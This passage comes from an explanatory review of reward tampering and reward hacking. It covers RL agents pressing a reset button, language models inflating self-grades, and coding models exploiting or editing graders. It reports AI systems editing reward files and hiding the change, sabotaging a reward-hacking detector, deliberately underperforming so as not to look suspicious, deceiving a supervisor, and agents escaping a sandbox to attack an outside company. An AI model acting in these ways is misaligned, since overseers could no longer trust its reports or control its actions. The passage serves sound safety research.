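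Metoyer made the checks on real layouts after the experiments and checked only a sample. The checks also assume an agent that can see the whole grid, whereas the trained agents saw only a seven-by-seven-square window. But the margin is wide, so a perfect reward-maximiser would tamper here and still do its job.

### What the agents learned

Metoyer trained 20 agents in each setting for two million steps and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its episodes near the end of training. Some runs used advantage normalisation, which rescales the learning signals within each batch of experience to a standard size.

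| Task | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without reset | Solved with reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The DoorKey rows add up to the totals given earlier, 71 of 80 without the reset and 2 of 80 with it. Performance collapsed in KeyCorridor, where fewer agents succeeded than the six Metoyer had expected.

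This is surprising because failing the task earned the agents less reward than completing it would have, whereas most work on tampering concerns agents that earn more reward by using the exploit. When Metoyer replayed the trained DoorKey agents, they collected 93–96% of the 0.75 available for satisfaction, but less than half of the total reward that the best solutions earned. Most episodes (73–92%) included picking up the key, but the agents unlocked the door in no more than 17% of them.

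When the needs grew slowly, the agents typically pressed the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, and when the needs grew quickly, on 19% or 27%. An agent that chose at random among its seven actions would press it on 14% of steps, so the agents had not simply become addicted to it. The rest of their behaviour remained close to random. In Metoyer's summary, PPO failed to learn the task and adjusted how often it pressed the reset to how fast the needs grew.

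Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. A random agent presses about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, so it keeps its needs low and already collects most of the satisfaction reward. Training then mainly teaches it when to press. Each press brings relief at once, while reaching the goal is rare for an agent that moves almost at random, so the frequent signal may outweigh the rare one. The records are consistent with this. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents with the reset reached the goal at some point, half of them within about 27,000 steps, but very few learned to do it again.

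The satisfaction reward helped as long as the agents could not fill it themselves. In DoorKey with normalisation on, 11 of 20 agents solved the task with the task reward alone. Adding the satisfaction reward at the slower growth rate raised this to 20, but adding the reset as well lowered it to 1.

These results fit Turner's claim that reward-trained agents need not maximise reward. But tampering is still a concern, because the reset ruined training without any agent needing to plan for reward or understand what the reset did. Turner's precaution of keeping the button away from the agents would have prevented this.

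### The effect of charging for each press

Metoyer also made agents pay for each press, in DoorKey with slow growth and normalisation on.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing | Runs with at least one press per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 20 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 7 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% | 0 of 20 |

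With a penalty of 0.1, the agents did learn the task, but more slowly than agents that had no reset. Metoyer did not test any penalties between 0.01 and 0.1. That range includes 0.0114, the penalty above which the best policy in the simplified grid stops pressing.

A rough calculation suggests why a penalty of 0.01 per press was too small. With later steps discounted as in PPO, a random agent's presses over a full episode would reduce its return by about 0.14, far less than the 0.75 it can gain from satisfaction. At a penalty of 0.1, they would reduce it by about 1.4, more than the agent can gain from satisfaction. A designer who sets the penalty based on what a perfect agent would do could therefore set it too low for an agent that is still learning.

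### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down 23 hypotheses over four rounds of experiments, each before its round began, and the results did not support nine of them. For the last three rounds, Metoyer also recorded a digital fingerprint of the predictions file before training, but the only evidence of the timing is Metoyer's own statement.

Three of the failed predictions concern the reset. Metoyer predicted that a cost of 0.1 would be too low, so that 17 of 20 agents would still press and only 3 would solve the task. Instead, 7 pressed and all 20 solved it. Metoyer also expected that at least a fifth of the agents that reached the goal and later failed would have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. This changed the interpretation of these failures, from the reset drawing agents away from the task to agents never learning it. The third prediction was that normalisation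 would make more agents press heavily, but all of them pressed heavily with or without it.

Five more concern what Metoyer calls farming, in which an agent without a reset repeatedly drops the key and picks it up again to relieve the same need. Farming is reward hacking without tampering with the reward signal. In DoorKey with normalisation on, it became more common as the needs grew faster, from none of 20 runs at 1/160 per step to 18 of 20 at 1/30. Like pressing the reset, farming left the agent with less reward overall, because the needs it neglected took away more reward than grasping the key added.

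Metoyer's formula for the temptation to farm did not predict where farming occurred. The idea that agents farm because they discover farming before the goal also failed, since starting them in the goal room early in training made no difference. Metoyer expected larger satisfaction rewards to produce more farming with normalisation off, but no run produced farming at any reward size. In KeyCorridor, Metoyer predicted 12 farmers out of 20 at the fastest growth rate, but none persisted. A control that rewarded each event only once should have had no farmers, but the counting rule classified all ten agents as farmers when they were only dragging out their episodes.

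The ninth failed prediction was that needs which keep growing would hurry agents along. They learned no faster than agents whose needs stayed put.

The cap may have limited farming in some conditions. With normalisation off, no DoorKey agent farmed the capped reward, but all 20 farmed an uncapped fixed bonus for every pick-up, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. All of these results come from one learning algorithm, PPO, with nearly the same settings. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages random behaviour, and this setting may matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

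## Rewards a model computes about itself

Metoyer had to add a special action before the agents could change their own reward. A language model needs no such action if its reward comes from its own output or internal state, such as a grade it gives itself or its confidence in an answer. Each training step changes the model, and the changed model then produces the next reward. Training can therefore raise the reward without improving the model's work, even if the model has no plan to tamper.

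Developers use these rewards because independent checks take a lot of work. Someone has to supply correct answers or write scoring programs, which have their own tampering problems, and unsolved problems have no known answers to check against.

### A model that grades its own work

Africa and Ting begin with a proof that, under certain conditions, tampering always beats working. The agent maximises a reward between 0 and 1 that depends only on its observations, under three assumptions:

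1. One action, the wireheading action, always produces an observed reward of 1.
2. Actions that work on the task produce an average observed reward of at most r, which is below 1.
3. The wireheading action is available in every state.

The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. Wireheading at every step earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most that any agent could earn. If the agent works on the task for one step instead, it earns at most r at that step and γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Wireheading is therefore better by at least

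1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r,

which is greater than zero.

This is the earlier one-step comparison repeated forever, with the cost of tampering set to zero. The proof covers only agents that act optimally, and Metoyer's agents did not.

A language model that writes an answer and then grades it from 0 to 1 meets the assumptions if the grade is its reward and its honest grades would average below 1. It can write a 1 after any answer, including nonsense. To test whether models learn to do this in training, Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary.

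The experiment had three training conditions. In the first, the models did not grade themselves, and the reward was an external score. In the second, the models graded themselves, but the reward was still the external score. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference in their results should come from using the grade as the reward.

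On summarisation, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the reward came from an external score and the model did not grade itself, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Both are overlap scores, so 0.20 does not mean that one summary in five was good.

The training method makes an answer and its grade more likely together whenever the reward exceeds a running average of recent rewards. When the grade is the reward, a poor summary followed by a 1 gets the same boost as a good summary followed by a 1, so the model can drift towards high grades.

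Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. With the grade as reward, inflation was about 0.92 on summarisation but only 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that the incentive to give a high grade is stronger on an ambiguous task, where honest work brings a less certain reward.

Mistral was a partial exception, since it inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that a sufficiently capable model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. But in this condition a correct answer added no reward unless it led Mistral to give itself a higher grade, so Mistral may just have kept a skill it already had.

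Separating the grade from the reward reduced inflation on summarisation to about 0.55 and left little or none on the other two tasks. The remaining overconfidence is unsurprising, because nothing in that condition rewarded accurate grades. It would still matter to a developer who used the grades for something else, such as choosing which summaries to publish. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades did not affect its reward, but their experiments do not test this.

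Self-grading can work better when the answer is easy to check. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The reward was the model's own verdict on whether its solution was right. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its verdicts and they became less accurate, but their accuracy then recovered, and true performance kept rising. A model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. A version that had not been trained to follow instructions succeeded with only one of the two prompts that asked it to check its answer.

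### Rewards for confidence and agreement

Other methods don't ask the model for a grade at all. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A confidence reward is high when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. One version is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, with a minus sign:

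reward = −(H₁ + H₂ + … + H_T) / T,

where T is the number of tokens in the response and each H is −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69. A 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.33, so it earns more. Another version, self-certainty, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all tokens.

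Agreement rewards compare several answers to the same question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times. They treated the most common final answer as correct, gave a reward of 1 to every response that reached it and 0 to the rest, and updated the model. If 14 of the 32 responses gave the answer 12 and no other answer was as common, those 14 earned the reward even if the right answer was 15.

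This can help partly because a model's most common answer over many tries is right more often than a single answer, so training towards the majority can improve the answer it gives when it has only one try. Confidence rewards can also help merely by making the model finish its answer in the format that the test requires. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects on 500 mathematics problems.

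| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

A test that counted only properly formatted answers would show a gain of 28 by step 20, although the model solved two fewer problems. By step 40 the gain had almost disappeared and the model solved 30 fewer. Zhang and colleagues give the total solved at step 40 as 235, but in their breakdown that is the number of wrong answers. They attribute the decline to overconfidence. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, became rarer as training continued.

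### How a wrong majority can still teach

He and colleagues show mathematically that agreement rewards amplify whatever the model already prefers. Let p be the probability that the model gives its most common answer to a problem. Under a standard training objective, which penalises the model for moving away from its previous version with strength β, the best new probability is

p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

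Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and the multiplier is 2. Over four rounds, the wrong answer's probability would rise to 57%, 73%, 84% and 91%, while the right answer's would fall to 4%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. But if the majority answer stays the same and keeps gaining, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result.

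He and colleagues tested the idea by training a model with a confidence reward on 25 problems, one at a time. The model's preferred answer changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, on only three of them.

But the formula describes each problem in isolation, while training on one problem affects the others. When He and colleagues trained the model on six problems that it mostly got wrong, it learned to solve two problems outside the training set. In another experiment, they trained on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and scores on separate mathematics tests still improved.

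*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Training adds up the changes suggested by a batch of problems and applies the total to the model. In typical batches, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little damage by itself, but many wrong votes can do more if they push the model in the same direction.

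The errors largely cancel if their directions are unrelated. Over a batch of B problems, the sum of unrelated errors grows in proportion to √B, while the part the problems have in common grows in proportion to B. A batch four times larger therefore has four times the useful signal but only twice the error. Wilson and colleagues measured the updates at the start of training on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, they found that rewarding majority answers pushed the models in the same direction as rewarding correct answers. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, and they estimate that the total update still made the model better at 82% of them.

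Errors don't cancel when they share a pattern. Wilson and colleagues compared update directions on a scale where 1 means the same as training on correct answers and 0 means unrelated. Flipping about 20% of the correct labels at random left the score at about 1. Flipping the same share by a rule that favoured short responses reduced it to 0.29, and flipping 31% by that rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. Self-certainty, which favours confident responses on every problem, scored 0.90.

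These results help explain the early gains, but Wilson and colleagues analysed only about 20 training steps, and even by then rewarding correct answers worked better than rewarding majority votes. The model's accuracy when it voted over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct answers as the reward, but only to 77.2% with majority votes.

### What happens when training continues

Shafayat and colleagues trained for much longer. On two sets of mathematics problems, training on majority votes did about as well at its peak as training on correct answers. On a third, harder set of more than 17,000 problems, the performance of the model trained on majority votes peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept producing improvements. After the collapse, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

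Always answering "0" maximizes this reward. If all 32 responses say "0", they all match the majority and earn 1. Larger batches would not cancel this error because it is an extreme case of one shared by many problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a model that reasoned correctly about a problem, then put a wrong "0" in the answer box to match the consensus.

Confidence rewards fail in other ways. He and colleagues tested one that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, and the model's responses became too short because this reward favours short ones. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token response scores 0.35 and a hundred-token response scores 0.00003. Rewards based on average entropy led the model to repeat itself instead, since a model can be very confident about the next word of a phrase it keeps repeating.

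He and colleagues suggested that adjusting for length would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four confidence rewards on programming problems. All four divide by length, but responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps, while the model's measured confidence rose. The best of the four scored 16.6% at step 30, higher than the 15.4% that training with real program tests reached at step 100. All four then stalled or declined, and the score with self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200.

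The collapse does not seem to result from a few bad settings. When He and colleagues tuned five confidence and agreement rewards separately, nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. Majority voting gave lasting improvement only to models with extra training in mathematics.

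*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* had also reported a collapse when models maximised self-certainty directly, but found that training remained stable when the reward only ranked responses relative to each other. Rahman and colleagues also compared responses within a group, and their models collapsed under prolonged training, so ranking responses this way may only delay the collapse.

Several remedies help, including training on fewer problems. He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer remained stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 collapsed in all three repeats. Shafayat et al. conjecture that on a small set the model soon settles on one answer to each problem. All its responses then earn the same reward, so there is nothing left to reinforce. The method is therefore useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions, but not for training it on an endless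 supply of new ones.

Developers can also stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues could tell when to stop by testing the model on 1% of the problems, for which they had correct answers. This restores an independent check, though one that needs few correct answers. Training on the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, and using majority answers from the original model as fixed labels prevented it in their tests. With fixed labels, the model gains nothing by giving the same answer to every problem, because the labels don't change with its answers. Shafayat and colleagues found that fixed labels worked about as well as updated ones, but Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model provided much less of the useful training signal.

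*Co-rewarding* compares the model's answers to a question with its answers to a reworded version, and reports more stable training. A model that always answers "0" would still give matching answers to both versions, so the method makes this bad solution harder to reach but does not eliminate it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes more generally that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness.

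The effect of majority voting also depends on what the model learned beforehand. Rahman and colleagues found that majority voting did not improve a small Llama model until they had trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect. Majority voting helped more when the model had also been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

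### Rewards read from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict something about the text, such as whether a claim in it is false. Activations can contain information that the model does not use when it writes, so a probe may detect an error that the model would not report if asked.

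In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. They had Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, answer questions in fields such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled the claims in its answers as true or false, and the researchers trained probes to predict those labels.

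One probe finds the factual claims in a response and another estimates whether each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two more probes grade the retractions and corrections, and their scores provide the reward. Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so that an unreadable response can't get a high reward just by scoring well on the probe.

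The main safeguard was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. Because training could change the text but not the copy, the trained model could not earn reward merely by changing its own activations. Misleading text could in principle still produce a high probe score.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model when it generated 32 possible interventions for each flagged claim and used the best-scoring one. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from fixing or retracting individual claims, and 35 from inserting the interventions into the response, which led the model to make fewer false claims in the rest of it. Goodfire's blog post *Features as Rewards* reports that the untrained model gained about 25 points from this last effect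 when it had the same monitoring. Much of the improvement therefore came from using probes to monitor the model rather than to reward it.

The system's monitor still caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model failed to deal properly with 42% of those it caught. But Prasad and colleagues found no sign that the model had gained by making fewer claims. Its responses averaged 63.4 factual claims, compared with 63.6 before training. Scores on ten standard tests changed by at most one point, except for a two-point drop on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, and the researchers estimate that using Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

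Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also judged the final results, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could have gone unnoticed in both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

After training, the reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. This is encouraging because optimising against an internal detector can change the activations it reads. Prasad and colleagues accept that their safeguard might fail with more training, and Goodfire describes the result as "only a first data point".

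An internal signal can also be a poor reward from the start. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* based its reward on features inside a robot-control model that, in a small pilot, had seemed to be associated with success. Using this reward to choose among possible actions easily raised the internal score, but the robot did not succeed more often.

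## Language models that tamper with the programs that score them

A developer can avoid the problems of self-grading by having a separate program score the model's work. This suits code especially well, because the scoring program can run the code and check the results. But the scoring program is also software, and a coding model has the skill to change it and sometimes has the access.

### How a program scores a coding model

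In a typical exercise, a model receives a written task, such as "write a function that sorts a list of numbers". It works in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can read files, run commands and save its work. A scoring program, or grader, then runs the finished code on a set of tests and turns the results into a number, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. This number is the reward during training and the score during an evaluation.

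Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts any list, but the tests check only three lists. A model could write a function that recognises those three lists and returns stored answers. This is reward hacking without tampering, because the tests run as written and accurately show what the function did on those lists. If the model instead edited the test file so that every test passes, or the grader so that it always returns 1, that would be reward tampering.

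Stored answers and tampering with the grader need different remedies. Adding tests that the model can't see catches stored answers but doesn't protect a grader that the model can overwrite. Running the grader on another machine protects it from editing, but the function with three stored answers still gets full marks if the tests are weak. Developers also have a reason to leave some tests in the sandbox, so that the model can run them as it works, as programmers normally do.

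*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model, whose code kept running out of time, wrote that the tests only called the main function and checked what it returned, so the model would report success immediately whenever the input was empty. Another wrote that it could read the answer from the test's variables. The first trick exploits a weak test, and the second would take information from the grader without altering it.

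Models seem to cheat more when they can see more of the program that scores them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the setup of a task. OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of research tasks that let it see the whole scoring function, compared with 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. The two sets differ in other ways, so seeing the scoring function may not explain the whole gap. METR rules out the explanation that the models misunderstood what users wanted, because the models disavowed cheating when asked about it.

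### From flattery to editing reward code

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model that learns minor forms of gaming will go on to edit its own reward code. They trained a model on a sequence of environments, each rewarding a more serious kind of gaming than the last. At first the model earned reward by agreeing with a user's political views. Later it could do so by altering a checklist so that unfinished tasks counted as done.

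The final environment was used only for testing, and in it the researchers gave the model a mock-up of the code that was training it, including the file that computed its reward. In one published example, a user asked the model to guess how many training steps were left and told it not to interfere with the reward function. The model wrote in its private reasoning that its reward was zero. It then changed the file to return a high reward and gave its guess without mentioning the change.

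Models that Denison and colleagues trained on the whole sequence changed their reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%. In seven of those trials, they also edited the tests that would have revealed the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials. At the other models' rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference.

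These models edited reward code in one of every 730 attempts, even though nobody had ever rewarded them for it. This low rate could still be dangerous, because training would have reinforced the edits if they had affected a real reward. A run of 30,000 attempts would contain about 40 edits to reinforce. This is why Turner advises keeping the reward button away from an agent.

Retraining the models not to game the early environments made tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it. Adding ordinary harmlessness training to the sequence also failed to prevent it. Tampering was very rare, though, even with every stage of the sequence designed to reward gaming. The experiment shows that gaming can generalise to tampering, but not how often it would in commercial training.

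### Misbehaviour that follows from learning to cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to commercial conditions in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They used coding environments from the company's real training that they knew a model could exploit. They taught the model several hacks, either by training it beforehand on invented documents that described them or by describing them in its instructions. Each hack made the test run report success for code that had not properly passed the tests.

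The model learned to use the hacks, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, it also began to misbehave more on unrelated tests, although training had never rewarded that misbehaviour. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, about half of its responses contained private reasoning about harmful goals followed by a reassuring answer. It also cooperated with fictional criminals.

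In another test, the model worked on code for a safety research project on detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. A working detector would have let developers catch and correct models like this one, so the sabotage resembles walking around the user in Everitt's grid to avoid a correction. The model had learned to fake test results and, without further training, also tried to interfere with the tools for supervising it.

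MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so training that rewards cheating would strengthen the other bad conduct too. Ordinary safety training, which uses conversations, made the model behave well in conversation, but much of its misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

They found three remedies that worked. The first was to stop the model from hacking during training, for example by penalising hacks that a classifier detected. The second was to vary the safety training so that it covered more than chat. The third, inoculation prompting, was to tell the model in a line of its instructions that hacking was acceptable in this setting. With that line, misbehaviour outside the coding tasks fell by 75–90%, although the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases.

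The last result supports the association explanation. The model cheated as much as before, but because it had permission, cheating no longer implied that it was the kind of agent that does harm. Similarly, people don't take a friend's bluffing at poker as evidence that she is a liar. Inoculation prompting doesn't repair the proxy, though, and the developer still ends up with a model that fakes its results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls it a partial remedy and cites later evidence that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

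Anthropic has kept working on the problem. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) mentions an August 2026 study in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. In October, MediaPost's *Anthropic Teaches 'Cheating' AI Models How To Behave* (2026) reported on the company's work with models that take shortcuts to a high score in training.

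### Cheating by frontier models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a long report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic released it only to selected partners because the model was skilled at breaking into computer systems. The *System Card* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model Anthropic had trained by essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because it is so capable.

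Two of the cases come from tests of how well Mythos Preview could do AI research. One task was to make a program that trains a language model run faster. The grader timed only one part of the program, and the model moved all the relevant computation to a part that was not timed, leaving a simple lookup in the timed part. The score therefore showed a large speed-up that had not happened. The other task was to build a system for forecasting a series of numbers. The model found the data on which the grader would test the forecasts and trained its system on that data. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary, reports that neither trick had appeared in an earlier model.

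In both cases the grader's code stayed the same. The clock correctly timed code that no longer did the work, just as a barometer under one of Armstrong's small domes correctly measures the pressure under the dome. In the forecasting task, the model changed the task so that it tested memory instead of prediction. A rule that forbade only edits to the grader would have allowed both.

In the third, stranger case, Højmark and colleagues report that the model gained access to the correct answers without authorisation, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A program that only maximised its score would have submitted the perfect answers. The officials in Xi'an reportedly did something similar when they unblocked their air samplers because the readings had become too low. In both cases, the cheats seem to have considered both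 the measurement and the person who might later check it.

Developers can sometimes detect such reasoning even when the model doesn't write it down. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used a monitor on Claude Opus 4.8 that reads the model's activations, the internal numbers described in the previous section. The monitor detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

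The evidence is stronger for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic describes in its *System Card* (June 2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Højmark and colleagues report that Fable 5 represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and that this distinction grew during training. The model also reasoned more about graders without writing that reasoning out. When researchers adjusted the activations to suppress the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation to earn reward.

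Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card reports hidden awareness of grading in about 24% of training episodes in the highest-risk coding environments, and describes 6% as actively exploitative. It also reports that when a coding session had ended with failing tests and missing features, the earlier model Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised it dishonestly 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. A model's reports can thus become much more honest while its reasoning about who is grading it increases.

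METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. The model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model on METR's standard setup.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models often didn't mention cheating in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model had to find a hidden piece of text while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives results for five models with 475 runs each. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. At this sample size, differences of two or three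 percentage points could be due to chance, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates probably isn't.

These rates include any forbidden shortcut, such as searching the web for the answer or attacking a computer that was not the target. Some models also probed the program that ran the test, which is closer to tampering.

The most serious incident happened in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay offline left their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the test. Faisal writes that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

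### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These cases show that models exploit graders, but they don't show why. A model might have learned a few tricks that happened to earn reward, as Turner's account would suggest, or it might be reward-seeking, meaning that it chooses its actions based on what it expects the grader to reward. The two can be hard to tell apart, and a reward-seeking model can also behave just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honest work.

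Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, test whether a model is seeking reward by changing what it believes about the grader. If the model's behaviour changes to match the new belief, even against the wishes of its user or developer, it is seeking reward.

Telling a model in its instructions what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because capable models may recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a trap and submitted the code that users preferred. The researchers instead trained each model on thousands of invented news articles, company memos, academic papers and other documents that stated as fact what the grader rewarded. The documents did not describe how AI models behaved, so the model could not copy behaviour from them.

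The beliefs mostly concerned matters of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. But a model that hears that the grader likes double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. The researchers therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted double quotes and OpenAI's leadership wanted single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. The basic measure is

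gap = (rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and leadership doesn't) − (rate when leadership wants them and the grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so the researchers mainly compare odds, the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it.

They first checked the method on models with known preferences, training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to favour the grader, users or leadership. The method correctly identified the favoured authority in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to favour users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The original model already favoured the grader, so the training may have been too weak to reverse this.

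The researchers then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3 that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of authorities and two directions of preference. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and leadership, so the model had not just become more responsive to authorities in general.

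A higher-stakes test used a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The documents described one authority as rewarding task completion by any means and the other as demanding honesty.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

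For the late checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were 6.7 in the first condition and 0.1 in the second, a ratio of about 68, compared with 2.1 for the early checkpoint. In one example, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would fail unfinished work, and chose to deceive the supervisor. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report to a regulator.

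The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before it read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewarded finished tasks. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped the deception. The model could keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

These results count against Turner's expectation that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce reward-seeking, since OpenAI had not set out to make o3 care about its grader. But the late checkpoint is not the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training may change the behaviour. The trend was also weaker on two of the four main sets of tasks, where the gap grew clearly for some pairs of authorities but the evidence for others was uncertain. The researchers found that the results weren't explained by later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or by longer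 reasoning making them recall the documents more often. They can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader.

Training a model specifically to cheat had an even larger effect in one case. The version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to hack rewards shifted its programming style towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. Learning to cheat can make a model more responsive to graders in general, but the size of the effect seems to depend on the model or on how it learned.

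### Lower cheating rates in late 2026

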